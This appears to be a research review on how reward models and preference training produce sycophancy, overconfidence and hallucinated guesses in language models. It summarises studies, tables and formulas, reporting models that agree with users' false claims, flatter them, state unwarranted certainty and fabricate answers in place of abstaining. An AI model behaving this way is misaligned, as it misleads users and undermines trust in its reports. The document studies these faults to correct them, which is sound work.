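$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\Bigl(\sum_{i=1}^{23} \alpha_i \phi_i\Bigr)$$

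Here $\phi_i$ is 1 if answer A shows more of feature $i$, −1 if B does and 0 if they are equal, and $\alpha_i$ is the weight estimated for that feature from the crowdworkers' choices. The regression correctly predicted 71.3% of choices in pairs that were not used to fit it, about as well as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data, so the 23 features probably cover most of what such a model can learn from the data.

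Agreement with the user's views was consistently one of the most predictive features, though not always the first. Its effect was still small, since no feature changed an answer's chance of winning by more than about 6 percentage points, all else equal. Truthfulness also helped an answer win. If agreement had the full 6-point effect, an agreeing answer would beat an otherwise equal one 56% of the time. For a model that initially agreed half the time, the ideal solution with $\beta = 0.1$ would then raise agreement to about 92%.

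However, agreeing with the user isn't always a fault, because sometimes the user is right. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, a study from Meta, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) therefore had a language model judge both whether each user's claim was valid and how far each answer agreed with it. They did this for hh-rlhf, votes from Chatbot Arena (a site where users compare two models' answers) and Community Alignment, which has annotators from five countries. The table shows how often the preferred answer was the more agreeable one, minus how often it was the less agreeable one, as a percentage of comparisons.

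| Dataset | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| hh-rlhf | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

In two of the datasets, the preference for agreement is stronger for valid factual claims than for invalid moral ones, which is roughly what one would want. Chatbot Arena is the worrying exception. Its voters judge answers to their own messages, as ChatGPT users do when they press a thumbs button, whereas the crowdworkers behind hh-rlhf only acted as if the requests were theirs. This might explain the difference and would fit OpenAI's account, but the datasets also differ in their questions and in the models that wrote the answers.

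### Reward models and AI judges can exaggerate a bias

A reward model can also favour a feature more than people do. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* for five features: length, list formatting, jargon, vagueness and sycophancy. For each feature, they used the double-rewriting method of Reber and colleagues to make 100 pairs of answers that differed mainly in that feature. For sycophancy, the questions contained an opinion, such as "Isn't modern art just lazy compared to classical techniques?" Three people judged each pair by majority vote. Four reward models scored the same pairs, and three general-purpose language models also judged them.

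Averaged over the five features, the models' choice conflicted with the human majority in 39.4% of cases. On average, the reward models favoured these features (a correlation of +0.36 between a feature's presence and their choices), while people mildly disliked them (−0.12). For example, the reward models picked the version with more jargon 47.5% of the time, compared with 20.9% for people.

The training data suggests how this can happen. When only one of two answers contained jargon, annotators chose that answer 54.4% of the time, perhaps because it was better in other ways. A reward model trained on such choices can learn to give higher scores for the jargon itself. It can therefore exaggerate a bias that people barely have, or even reward something they dislike when they judge it on its own. Confident wording may benefit in the same way, as the next section describes.

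For flattery, the averages hide a difference between the reward models and the general-purpose models. The four reward models picked the sycophantic version about as often as people did, or slightly less. The general-purpose models picked it in roughly 75% to 85% of cases, compared with about 50% for people. The reward models disagreed with the human majority on 40.6% of the sycophancy pairs, but two judges choosing between the answers at random would disagree on 50%, so this rate is little evidence of a bias towards flattery.

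Bharadwaj and colleagues then tried to correct the reward models by retraining them on new pairs, in which the answer people had originally chosen beat a rejected answer rewritten to contain the unwanted feature. After retraining, the models disagreed with people 32.5% of the time on average, down from 39.4%. The average difference between how often models and people picked the biased version fell from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points, and scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, barely changed. Jargon and vagueness accounted for most of the improvement. On sycophancy, disagreement rose from 40.6% to 44.4%, well within the margin of error. These reward models had not favoured flattery more than people did, so there was little to correct. The experiment didn't train an assistant on the corrected reward models, so it doesn't show whether one would behave differently.

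The bias of AI judges matters because developers increasingly use them in place of human raters. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested whether this bias passes to an assistant trained on a judge's scores. They picked 20 desirable-sounding values that seemed likely to encourage sycophancy and asked Claude Opus to write a grading rubric for each, without mentioning sycophancy. The rubric for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". For each value, they then used reinforcement learning on an AI judge's scores to train two copies of a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, one under a rubric that emphasised the value and the other under a rubric that favoured its opposite.

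The first group ended up agreeing inappropriately 39.9% of the time on average, and the second 36.9%. The first group's rate was higher for all 20 values, and the average difference grew during training from 0.3 points at step 10 to 3.0 at step 1,000. Since the rubric was what differed within each pair, this is good evidence that a reward can cause sycophancy, but the effect is small. A copy trained under a neutral rubric still agreed inappropriately 37.9% of the time. For 20 randomly chosen values, the differences went in both directions.

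### Why more training on a reward can raise or lower agreement

Optimizing harder for Claude 2's reward, which had some bias towards agreement, had mixed effects on how much models agreed with users. Sharma and colleagues found that biased feedback and the repetition of users' mistakes both increased during Claude 2's reinforcement learning. But when they used the same reward model to pick the best of up to 32 responses from another model, the selected responses repeated users' mistakes less often and deferred less to users' wrong answers.

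Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive the condition under which agreement with a false claim increases. In the notation of the first section, the ideal solution changes the probability of agreement by

$$P_{\pi^*}(\text{agree}) - P_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}(\text{agree}) = \frac{p(1-p)}{Z}\,\bigl(m_{\text{agree}} - m_{\text{correct}}\bigr)$$

where $p$ is the starting model's probability of agreeing, $m_{\text{agree}}$ and $m_{\text{correct}}$ are the averages of $e^{r/\beta}$ over its agreeing and correcting answers, and $Z$ is the average over all its answers. If the starting model almost never agrees with the false claim, $p(1-p)$ is close to zero and the reward usually has little to amplify.

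The exponential gives the highest-scoring answers extra weight. Suppose a model agrees with the user half the time and corrects them the other half. Every correction scores 1. Nine in ten agreeing answers score 0, but one in ten is charming enough to score 2, so agreement averages only 0.2. With $\beta = 1$, agreement falls from 50% to 38%, but with $\beta = 0.25$ it rises to 85%, because the charming answers receive most of the weight.

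For 266 common misconceptions, Sharma and colleagues generated thousands of answers that agreed with the user and kept the most convincing one for each. Claude 2's reward model scored these sycophantic answers above bare corrections 95% of the time. Corrections that explained the mistake usually scored higher than the sycophantic answers, but on the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic answers still scored higher 45% of the time.

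### Sycophancy before preference training

Claude 2 was already sycophantic when its reinforcement learning began, so the reward can't have been the only cause. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) followed three open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters through each stage of training. They measured whether the models abandoned correct answers when users objected, echoed users' opinions, and validated users who asked for personal advice.

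On the advice questions, most of the increase came with supervised fine-tuning. OLMo 3's score rose from 52.9% in the base model to 83.9% after that stage, and preference training added only 4 points. Preference training raised sycophancy in four of the nine combinations of model and test, by 4.2 points on average. But supervised fine-tuning also reduced the rate at which OLMo 3 gave up correct answers, from 78.4% to 60.5%.

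This is strong evidence that preference training didn't cause most of the sycophancy in these three models. It doesn't contradict OpenAI's account, which concerns a sudden increase in a model that had already been through post-training. Rewards could still have contributed, since the models that wrote the example answers may themselves have been rewarded for agreeing.

### Sycophancy in 2026 models and its effects on users

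Current models differ widely in how often they agree with users inappropriately. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 of them, including GPT-5.2, Claude 4.6 Opus and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 3,298 messages designed to elicit unwarranted agreement. The rate ranged from 0.18% to 47.88% and averaged about 22%. It was higher when the user seemed unwilling to hear disagreement (34.2%) than when they seemed open to it (14.0%). The messages were synthetic and the models ran without extended reasoning, so these figures aren't estimates of how often users encounter sycophancy in practice.

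Adding a one-paragraph profile of the user just before the message raised the rate in every model, by 7.0 points on average. The increase was 21.4 points for GPT-4o Mini and 0.3 for Claude 4.6 Opus. A profile of someone else had no clear effect. Training was the same with and without the profile, so the increase comes from the prompt. OpenAI had said that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases but that it had no evidence of a broad effect. The newer results suggest that the effect may be broad, at least for explicit profiles.

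*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) compared models by release date and found that all of them agreed with and flattered participants on average, with no significant trend since 2024. More reassuringly, it found that chatbots made more sycophantic than any of the ordinary models did not polarise people's choices. Other experiments, cited by Yang, Zehr and colleagues, found that sycophantic models made people more extreme and overconfident in their attitudes, reduced their willingness to act for others' benefit and encouraged dependence. These findings can all be true, since a conversation may change what people think of themselves without changing the choice that an experiment measures.

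*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) cites research in which participants trusted sycophantic models more and rated them as less biased. If ChatGPT's users react the same way, their thumbs ratings will tend to reward sycophancy even when those users want honest answers.

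## Too much stated confidence after preference training

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gave an early sign that post-training can make a model overconfident. It plotted the model's confidence in its answers against its accuracy, before and after post-training. The base model's confidence closely matched its accuracy, but the match was much weaker after post-training. In 2024, Zhou and colleagues reported that annotators mark down answers that express uncertainty.

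Together these findings suggest that preference training creates an incentive to sound confident. Raters prefer confident answers, the reward model learns that preference, and the assistant learns to sound confident whether or not it is right. DeVilling (2025) makes the strongest version of this argument in *The Polite Liar*, claiming that confident fabrication results from the structure of RLHF. In one of his examples, a model gave the time in Tokyo as 3:47 PM and admitted only when challenged that it couldn't know. This fits the hypothesis, but a model that imitated people telling the time might do the same, and DeVilling offers no experiment to distinguish between the two explanations.

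Researchers can measure a model's confidence by reading the probabilities it gives to possible answers, asking it for a number, or judging its wording, and these measures can disagree. DeVilling imagines a model that is 70% confident on each of 50 questions, gets 35 right, and answers every one with "The answer is X." Its confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its readers see only certainty. The GPT-4 plots used probabilities, but raters see only the text, so the hypothesis about raters is mainly about wording and stated numbers.

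### A higher score for the same answer

In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested the hypothesis on confidence that models state as a number. They first had two pairs of models answer CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, and rate their confidence from 0 to 10. The versions with only supervised fine-tuning gave a range of scores, while the preference-trained versions gave mostly high ones.

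Leng and colleagues then tested the reward models on RewardBench, which has about 3,000 prompts, each with a better and a worse answer. They made two copies of the same answer and added a random confidence score of 7 to 10 to one copy and 0 to 3 to the other. The copies were otherwise identical, so this method avoids the side effects of rewriting that Reber and colleagues had to correct for. A good reward model should prefer the high score on the better answer and the low score on the worse one.

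ArmoRM, a reward model built on Llama 3 8B, preferred a high confidence score to a low one on 97% of the better answers, but also on 87% of the worse ones. When each better answer had a low score and its rival had a high one, ArmoRM picked the better answer 41% of the time, down from 92% without scores. Tülu 2 DPO, an assistant that can also serve as a reward model, had a milder bias and preferred the high score on 59% of the worse answers.

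The audit shows that these reward models favour high confidence scores regardless of the quality of the answer, but it doesn't show that raters taught them to. Leng and colleagues point out that preference datasets rarely contain explicit confidence scores, so the reward models must have generalised from something else, perhaps confident wording or the usual association of high ratings with good things.

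### Training on a corrected reward

To test whether the bias affects assistants, Leng and colleagues changed the reward in two ways and retrained. Both methods are variants of proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common algorithm for the reinforcement learning stage of RLHF.

The first, PPO-M, corrects the reward model. It fine-tunes the model on answers with high and low scores attached, using the loss

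$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\bigl(R(y_c,h) - R(y_c,l)\bigr) - \log \sigma\bigl(R(y_r,l) - R(y_r,h)\bigr)$$

where $y_c$ is the better answer, $y_r$ the worse one, and $h$ and $l$ are a high and a low confidence score. The loss falls as the reward model comes to prefer high confidence on better answers and low confidence on worse ones. One reward model had favoured the high score on 94% of the worse answers, and after this correction it did so on 38%. Its ability to pick the better of two answers without scores barely changed.

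PPO-C leaves the reward model alone. It removes the confidence score before the reward model sees the answer, then adjusts the reward:

$$r = \hat{r} + 2\,(\hat{r} - \bar{r})(s - 0.5)$$

Here $\hat{r}$ is the reward for the bare answer, $\bar{r}$ is a running average of recent rewards, and $s$ is the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1. If the average is 1.0, an answer with $\hat{r} = 1.5$ gets a total reward of 1.9 when the model states 90% confidence and 1.1 when it states 10%. An answer with $\hat{r} = 0.5$ instead gets 0.1 at 90% confidence and 0.9 at 10%.

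Neither method needs an answer key, because the reward model determines what counts as a good answer. But neither directly rewards accurate probabilities. The PPO-C adjustment is linear in $s$, so a model maximises its expected reward by stating full confidence when the answer's expected score is above average and zero otherwise, never by stating 60% for a 60% chance. Training that fully maximised this reward would replace one kind of miscalibration with another.

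Leng and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B and tested them on six datasets, with and without reasoning before the answer. They also ran two comparison groups. One used ordinary PPO on prompts that didn't ask for confidence, so there were no confidence scores for the reward model's bias to affect. The other used the same prompts as PPO-M, some of which asked for confidence, but kept the original reward model. The table shows averages over the twelve test conditions, with calibration error in percentage points.

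| Training | Llama 3 8B: error | Llama 3 8B: accuracy | Mistral 7B: error | Mistral 7B: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 38.7 | 54.9% | 36.9 | 58.5% |
| PPO, confidence not requested | 35.5 | 59.2% | 36.9 | 59.5% |
| PPO, confidence requested, original reward | 40.3 | 58.8% | 37.3 | 59.6% |
| PPO-M (corrected reward model) | 31.5 | 60.2% | 29.9 | 59.6% |
| PPO-C (corrected calculation) | 27.1 | 59.7% | 32.4 | 59.7% |

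The most informative comparison is between PPO-M and the group that used the same prompts with the original reward model, because only the reward model differs. PPO-M had lower calibration error in all 24 combinations of model and test condition, with little or no loss of accuracy. This is strong evidence that the reward affects how much confidence a model states.

The evidence that the biased reward created the overconfidence is much weaker. Both models were already badly overconfident after supervised fine-tuning, and training on the biased reward raised the average calibration error by only 1.6 points for Llama and 0.4 for Mistral. Leng and colleagues write that ordinary PPO made calibration worse, but it lowered Llama's error in 9 of 12 conditions, partly because its accuracy rose. The bias is more visible in the group that was asked for confidence during training, where Llama's error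 rose in 9 of 12 conditions even though its average accuracy improved.

The corrected rewards also didn't make the models' stated confidence much better at separating right answers from wrong ones. The usual measure of this is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, where 0.5 is chance. Llama's AUROC averaged 0.56 after supervised fine-tuning, 0.52 after training on the biased reward with confidence requested, and 0.56 after either correction. The corrections mainly lowered stated confidence overall, a change known in signal detection theory as a criterion shift.

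Leng and colleagues also adapted the PPO-M loss to direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains an assistant on preference pairs without a separate reward model. An existing DPO model had an error of 29.1 points on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, when it answered without reasoning. Further training with ordinary DPO on the new data reduced the error to 21.2, and adding the confidence comparisons reduced it to 10.4. About 40% of the total improvement therefore came from the extra data and training.

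### Hedged answers in newer reward models

A number from 0 to 10 is an artificial way to express confidence. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested wording, using five reward models that included the leader on RewardBench 2, a newer version of the benchmark. They compared "The answer is..." with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is..." on questions with known answers. If a reward model can do the task, its rewards should follow the order

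$$r(C) \ge r(C{+}U) \ge r(I{+}U) \ge r(I)$$

where $C$ is a correct answer, $I$ an incorrect one, and $U$ means that the answer expresses uncertainty.

All five reward models wrongly preferred a blunt incorrect answer to a hedged incorrect one. Hedging a correct answer also reduced the models' accuracy at choosing it over an incorrect one by 22.6% on average. So recent reward models are still biased toward confident answers, and this bias can outweigh correctness.

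To remove it, Fein and colleagues looked for a direction inside each reward model that separates hedged from direct answers. They took the model's average internal state for hedged answers, subtracted the average for direct ones, and scaled the result to a vector $p$ of length 1. They then removed some or all of that direction from each new internal state $h$:

$$h' = h - \alpha\,(p^{\top} h)\,p$$

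Setting $\alpha = 1$ removes everything along that direction. This reduced the penalty for hedging in all five models, while their average accuracy on RewardBench 2 stayed at 70.1%. Each model then tended to prefer direct answers on questions where it had identified the correct answer and hedged answers where it hadn't. The reward models apparently contained usable information about their own reliability, which the preference for directness had hidden.

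Confidence labels were harder to correct. Fein and colleagues measured how well each model's preferred label ("low", "medium" or "high") correlated with whether it had chosen the right answer. For one 8-billion-parameter model based on Qwen, removing the direction for confidence raised the correlation from 0.18 to 0.39. For the best-calibrated model, based on Llama, removing all of it cut the correlation from 0.35 to 0.13, while removing half left the correlation unchanged. In that model, the direction evidently combined the preference for confident labels with real information about correctness.

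The study shows that the incentive still exists in reward models that developers use, but it didn't train any assistants on the corrected rewards. The evidence that assistants respond to such an incentive comes from the older, smaller models that Leng and colleagues retrained.

### Reward training can distort probabilities by itself

The GPT-4 plots need a different explanation, because a model's probabilities can become overconfident even if raters have no preference for confident wording. Suppose a model faces many questions that it can't tell apart. Its first choice is right 60% of the time and its second choice 40%. If it gives its first choice probability $q$, its average loss in next-token prediction is

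$$-\bigl[0.6 \ln q + 0.4 \ln(1-q)\bigr]$$

This is 0.696 at $q = 0.7$ and reaches its minimum, 0.673, at $q = 0.6$. Training on prediction therefore pushes the model towards a probability that matches its accuracy.

If the same model is then trained with 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the first choice earns 0.6 points on average and the second 0.4. With $\beta = 0.1$, the ideal solution from the first section gives the first choice a probability of about 92%. Without the drift penalty, that probability would be 100%. The first choice is still right only 60% of the time. Because training favors the answer that earns more, the model's probabilities no longer show how likely each answer is to be correct.

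Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, develop the prediction half of this argument and test it in more than 650 evaluations. For each question they sampled 50 answers, grouped those with the same meaning, and used the largest group's share of the answers as the model's confidence. Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, including those with fewer than a billion parameters. Many post-trained models were overconfident.

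Nakkiran and colleagues also compared three versions of Mistral 7B. The base and supervised fine-tuned versions were better calibrated, while the version further trained with DPO was clearly miscalibrated. This suggests that the preference stage caused the miscalibration, at least in this model. Calibration can also fail without reward training, since base models that reasoned before answering were underconfident on mathematics problems. Their theory is consistent with this result because it predicts calibration only when a model can anticipate its likely answers before it starts writing.

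Two 2026 studies compare imitation and reward training more directly. In *Know When You're Wrong*, Xie, Liu and Yao (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on the same data in three ways: supervised fine-tuning, DPO and GRPO. GRPO is a reinforcement learning algorithm that samples several answers to each question and strengthens those that score above the group's average. They measured confidence as the probability the model gave to its chosen label or, for open questions, to "Yes" when asked whether its answer was correct. They averaged the results over seven tasks.

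| Training | Accuracy | Calibration error (points) | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 78.2% | 16.3 | 0.806 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 82.0% | 3.4 | 0.879 |
| GRPO | 80.6% | 13.5 | 0.809 |
| DPO | 81.3% | 11.7 | 0.785 |

The paper's abstract says that GRPO and DPO degraded the reliability of the model's confidence. The table only weakly supports this, because calibration error fell under both methods and only DPO lowered the AUROC. The paper discusses PPO only in theory. In the experiment, imitation removed most of the overconfidence, while more reward training left most of it in place. The starting model had already been through reinforcement learning, so the experiment can't show how GRPO or DPO would affect a well-calibrated model.

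Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues (2026), in *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs*, found much the same with three Qwen3 models and a right-or-wrong reward. On CommonsenseQA, supervised fine-tuning cut the 8-billion-parameter model's calibration error from 16.8 to 6.0 points, while GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, cut it only to 14.8. GRPO's small improvement came largely from better accuracy, since the smallest model, whose confidence they plotted, still gave most of its answers a probability near 100%. Yaldiz and colleagues explain that a reasoning model decides on its answer while reasoning, so the final token only copies that decision. If none of the sampled attempts has a well-calibrated final token, reinforcement learning has no better example to reinforce.

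By contrast, *Calibration-Aware Policy Optimization for Reasoning LLMs* (2026) reports that GRPO-style training made calibration worse in its experiments. The results may differ because the models that Xie and Yaldiz used were already overconfident before training and had less room to get worse.

### More confidence in the model's own answers

Part of the overconfidence depends on how the conversation is formatted. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* separates the effect of formatting from that of post-training by testing six models in three forms: the base version, the post-trained version with the same plain prompt, and the post-trained version with its chat template, which marks each speaker's turn. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, post-training raised the calibration error of the answer probabilities by 13.1 points on average, and the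 chat template added another 2.7. The effect of post-training ranged from about 2 points for Llama 3.1 70B to 32 for Gemma 3 4B, which suggests that the details of a model's training matter a lot.

The template has a larger effect when the model has to judge an answer. The researchers presented each of the four options in turn, either as the model's own reply or as part of the user's message, and asked the model how likely it was to be correct. On average, confidence was 16 to 27 points higher when the option appeared as the model's own reply, depending on how they asked. Only one option can be correct, so the four confidences should add up to 100%. They added up to 135–243% when the options appeared in the user's message and 198–315% when they appeared as the model's own replies. GPT-5.2 showed the same pattern, with differences of 8 to 22 points.

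Sycophancy would have the opposite effect, because a model that defers to users should be more confident in answers that come from them. The paper favours another possible explanation, that the model assumes it must have had a reason to give any answer that appears in its own turn. Whatever the explanation, the model's weights are the same in both cases, so this part of the overconfidence comes from the prompt. Post-training may have taught the model to respond to the prompt this way, but the experiment doesn't test that.

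Presenting the model's answer as the user's before asking about it is therefore an easy remedy, but it doesn't always close the gap with base models. When the researchers measured confidence as the probability of "true", the post-trained models had an average calibration error of 29 points, compared with 10 for the base models. Moving the answer to the user's message lowered the error by about 10 points, roughly half the difference.

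### Confidence in words and in probabilities

If reward training mainly distorts a model's probabilities, asking the model for a number might give a better estimate. According to *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Tian and colleagues reported in 2023 that the confidence post-trained models stated in words was better calibrated than the probabilities they gave their answers. This counts against the simplest version of the rater hypothesis, which predicts that training should distort wording most because raters see it. It fits better with the idea that training distorts the probabilities and leaves the underlying knowledge intact.

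The newer evidence doesn't support a general advantage for confidence stated in words. In the six post-trained models with chat templates, the average error was 22 points for answer probabilities and 61 for stated percentages. The comparison is somewhat unfair to stated percentages, because the probabilities of four options can't add up to more than 100%, but the models gave a separate percentage for each option, including the wrong ones, and nothing forced those to be consistent. The base models also had an average error of 39 points when asked for percentages, so much of the problem with stated numbers existed before post-training. Stating a sensible percentage may partly be a skill that these models lack.

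The idea that knowledge survives has better support. In the experiment by Xie and colleagues, the starting model was poorly calibrated, but its AUROC was about 0.81, so its confidence separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well. GRPO left the AUROC unchanged, and supervised fine-tuning then cut the calibration error to 3.4 points. An inability to tell right answers from wrong ones therefore doesn't explain most of this model's miscalibration, although its imperfect AUROC shows that it couldn't recognise all its mistakes.

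The distortion still matters when software relies on the model's confidence. Xie and colleagues built a system that looks up documents only when the model's confidence in its first answer falls below a threshold. With the original model, raising the threshold from 10% to 90% increased the share of questions that triggered a search only from 25% to 31%, because most confidences were close to 0 or 100%. After supervised fine-tuning, the same change increased the share from 2% to 84%.

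## Guessing when the right answer is "I don't know"

Many models rarely decline to answer when they are unsure. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) asked three assistants what PGGB stands for. ChatGPT answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude named an investment fund, and DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three answers were wrong, and none of the assistants said it didn't know.

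The paper is the *Nature* version of the 2025 preprint that opened with Kalai's birthday. It argues that learning to predict text produces some false statements even if all the training text is true, and that the usual way of grading models then favours guessing over admitting ignorance.

### Errors from clean training text

Suppose a base model has learned from error-free text that includes many birthdays, but not Anna's. Given "Anna was born on", it can predict that a date comes next, but not which one. Its best prediction spreads the probability over all 365 dates, 364 of which are wrong. Predicting "I don't know" would be less accurate, because text that begins this way nearly always goes on to give a date.

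Kalai and colleagues generalise this by comparing two tasks: producing true statements and recognising them. Imagine a test in which half the statements are true ones from the training distribution and half are random plausible falsehoods. The model counts as accepting a statement if it gives it a probability above $1/|\mathcal{E}|$, where $|\mathcal{E}|$ is the number of plausible falsehoods. Then

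$$\mathrm{err} \;\ge\; 2\,\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{test}} - \frac{|\mathcal{V}|}{|\mathcal{E}|} - \delta$$

Here $\mathrm{err}$ is the share of the model's output that is false, $\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{test}}$ is the share of test statements it misjudges, and $|\mathcal{V}|$ is the number of valid statements. The last term, $\delta$, is a weak measure of miscalibration, equal to the difference between how often the model produces statements above the threshold and how often the training text contains them.

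The proof treats the two kinds of test error, accepted falsehoods and rejected truths, separately. A falsehood that the model accepts appears in the test with probability $1/(2|\mathcal{E}|)$, but the model produces it with probability above the threshold of $1/|\mathcal{E}|$, at least twice as often. Rejected truths also imply false output. A calibrated model produces below-threshold statements about as often as they appear in the training text, but at most $|\mathcal{V}|/|\mathcal{E}|$ of its output can be both below the threshold and true, so the rest of its below-threshold output must be false.

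Training on prediction tends to keep $\delta$ small, because otherwise the model could lower its loss by scaling the probabilities of all the accepted statements up or down. For birthdays, $|\mathcal{V}|/|\mathcal{E}|$ is also small. If the model can't tell true birthdays from false ones at all, it gets about half the test wrong, and nearly every birthday it produces is wrong.

For arbitrary facts like these, the error rate should be at least roughly the share of training facts that appear exactly once. That share is a standard estimate, due to Alan Turing, of how much remains unseen. If 20% of birthday facts appear once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. For a hundred million training examples, the exact bound is lower by about 2 percentage points plus $\delta$. Kalai and Vempala (2023) derived an earlier version of this result, without prompts or abstentions,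 in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*.

Models rarely get country capitals wrong, because the training text repeats them. Some errors have other causes. For example, DeepSeek-V3 miscounted the Ds in "DEEPSEEK", probably because it receives the word in chunks such as D/EEP/SEE/K. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 counts correctly by spelling the word out, so reasoning overcame this limit in ability.

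The bound applies only to models that stay close to the frequencies in their training text. A program that answers only the questions on a fixed list and otherwise says "I don't know" would make no errors. Post-training could therefore remove many of a base model's false statements by teaching it to abstain, even if the model learned no new facts.

### Why a guess beats "I don't know"

Most tests give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else. A guess with a 30% chance of being right therefore earns 0.3 points on average, while abstaining earns 0. Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten influential benchmarks and found that nine, including SWE-bench (a programming test) and Humanity's Last Exam (a collection of expert-level questions), give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, has a model grade answers from 1 to 10, but its instructions suggest a lower score for "I don't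 know" than for a fair answer with factual errors.

Their remedy is to choose a confidence threshold $t$ and subtract $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer, while abstaining still earns 0. Answering then pays if

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t} > 0$$

Multiplying by $1-t$ gives $p(1-t) > (1-p)t$, which simplifies to $p > t$. With $t = 0.75$, a wrong answer loses 3 points. A guess with a 30% chance of being right earns 0.3 − 0.7 × 3 = −1.8 points on average, while an answer with an 80% chance earns 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2. Setting $t = 0$ gives ordinary grading.

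Penalizing wrong answers is an old idea, and some national exams do it. The newer proposal is to state the penalty in each question, and to do this in the main benchmarks as well as in separate tests for hallucination (plausible false statements by a model). The same model can then guess when the penalty is low and say "I don't know" when it is high. If the penalty isn't stated, a model suited to one penalty will guess too often or too rarely under another.

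### Objections to the grading argument

In a post about the preprint, Kalai and colleagues argue that improving accuracy alone won't eliminate hallucinations, because some questions have no available answer, however large the model and however well it searches. They say hallucinations still aren't inevitable, because a model can always abstain. They also argue that the few existing hallucination tests can't outweigh the many benchmarks that reward guessing.

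They also concede that questions with a stated penalty are less like ordinary use, because users seldom say how serious an error would be. They acknowledge too that sorting answers into right, wrong and abstained leaves out hedged replies such as "I would guess…".

Right-or-wrong grading can explain why a model answers at all, but not why it sounds certain. A grader that checks only the date gives the same mark to "3 July" and to "perhaps 3 July, but I'm not sure". The certain tone is more likely to come from reward models, which tend to score confident wording higher.

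The argument shows that guessing is the best policy for a test-taker, but it doesn't show that tests made any particular model guess. Benchmark scores aren't training rewards, though Kalai and colleagues connect the two by pointing out that developers use the scores to choose data, algorithms and models. This link is plausible, but developers who face the same leaderboards have produced models that abstain at very different rates.

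### How often current models guess

In February 2026, Kalai and colleagues tested four models on SimpleQA's 4,326 short factual questions. They then added a simple safeguard in which the model answers twice, judges whether its answers agree, and abstains if they don't. The table gives percentages of all questions. The figures for wrong answers and abstentions are calculated from the models' scores with and without a one-point penalty, so they may be off by about a percentage point.

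| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer | Right, with safeguard | Wrong, with safeguard | No answer, with safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 | 28 | 1 | 61 | 9 | 30 |
| GPT-5 | 49 | 44 | 7 | 42 | 14 | 44 |
| Grok 4 | 49 | 47 | 4 | 36 | 15 | 49 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 | 30 | 33 | 34 | 20 | 46 |

Gemini 3 Pro was the most accurate but almost never abstained. Claude Opus 4.5 abstained on a third of the questions. The safeguard cut Gemini's wrong answers by about two thirds but lowered its accuracy by 10 points, so a developer who cares mainly about accuracy would leave it out.

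Some of the guessing depends on whether the prompt states a penalty for wrong answers. When it stated a one-point penalty, average scores rose for all four models even without the safeguard, from 0.05 to 0.18 for GPT-5 and from 0.02 to 0.22 for Grok 4. But when the stated penalty was 3 or 9 points, all four models averaged below zero, so they were still overconfident and would have scored higher by never answering.

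A comparison of two smaller OpenAI models gives better evidence that a model can abstain selectively. GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% of the questions correctly and 20.8% wrongly, and abstained on the rest (63.2%). When instructed that only correct answers earned credit, it abstained on 1.5%. Correct answers rose to 21.8% and wrong answers to 76.7%. If its other answers stayed about the same, only 9% of the extra guesses were right, compared with 43% of its answers without the instruction, so it had mostly abstained on questions it would have got wrong.

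The other model, o4-mini, got 20.6% of questions right and 76.8% wrong under the ordinary prompt. Its accuracy is higher than GPT-5-mini's, but if each error lost a point, o4-mini would score −56 per hundred questions and GPT-5-mini would score −5.

Figures for newer models are harder to find. The website Live in the Future lists hallucination rates on another factual test, AA-Omniscience, of 86% for GPT-5.5, 50% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and 36% for Claude Opus 4.7. These can't be shares of all questions, because GPT-5.5 also got 57% right. If they are shares of the questions a model failed to answer correctly, GPT-5.5 answered about 37% of all questions wrongly and abstained on about 6%. The SimpleQA rates calculated that way are 86% for GPT-5 and 48% for Claude Opus 4.5. The newer figures are second-hand and come from a different test, so they are only a rough sign that the gap between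 OpenAI's and Anthropic's models has persisted.

### What reinforcement learning does to abstention

Right-or-wrong scores are also used as training rewards, where they can directly train the model to guess. Suppose GRPO, which strengthens answers that score above their group's average, samples eight attempts at a hard problem. One is a lucky right answer, five are wrong and two say "I don't know". If a right answer scores 1 and anything else scores 0, the average is 0.125, so the right answer is 0.875 above average and each of the others is 0.125 below. The six attempts that gave an answer are on average 0.04 above the group's average, while the two abstentions are 0.125 below. Training therefore shifts the model from abstaining towards answering.

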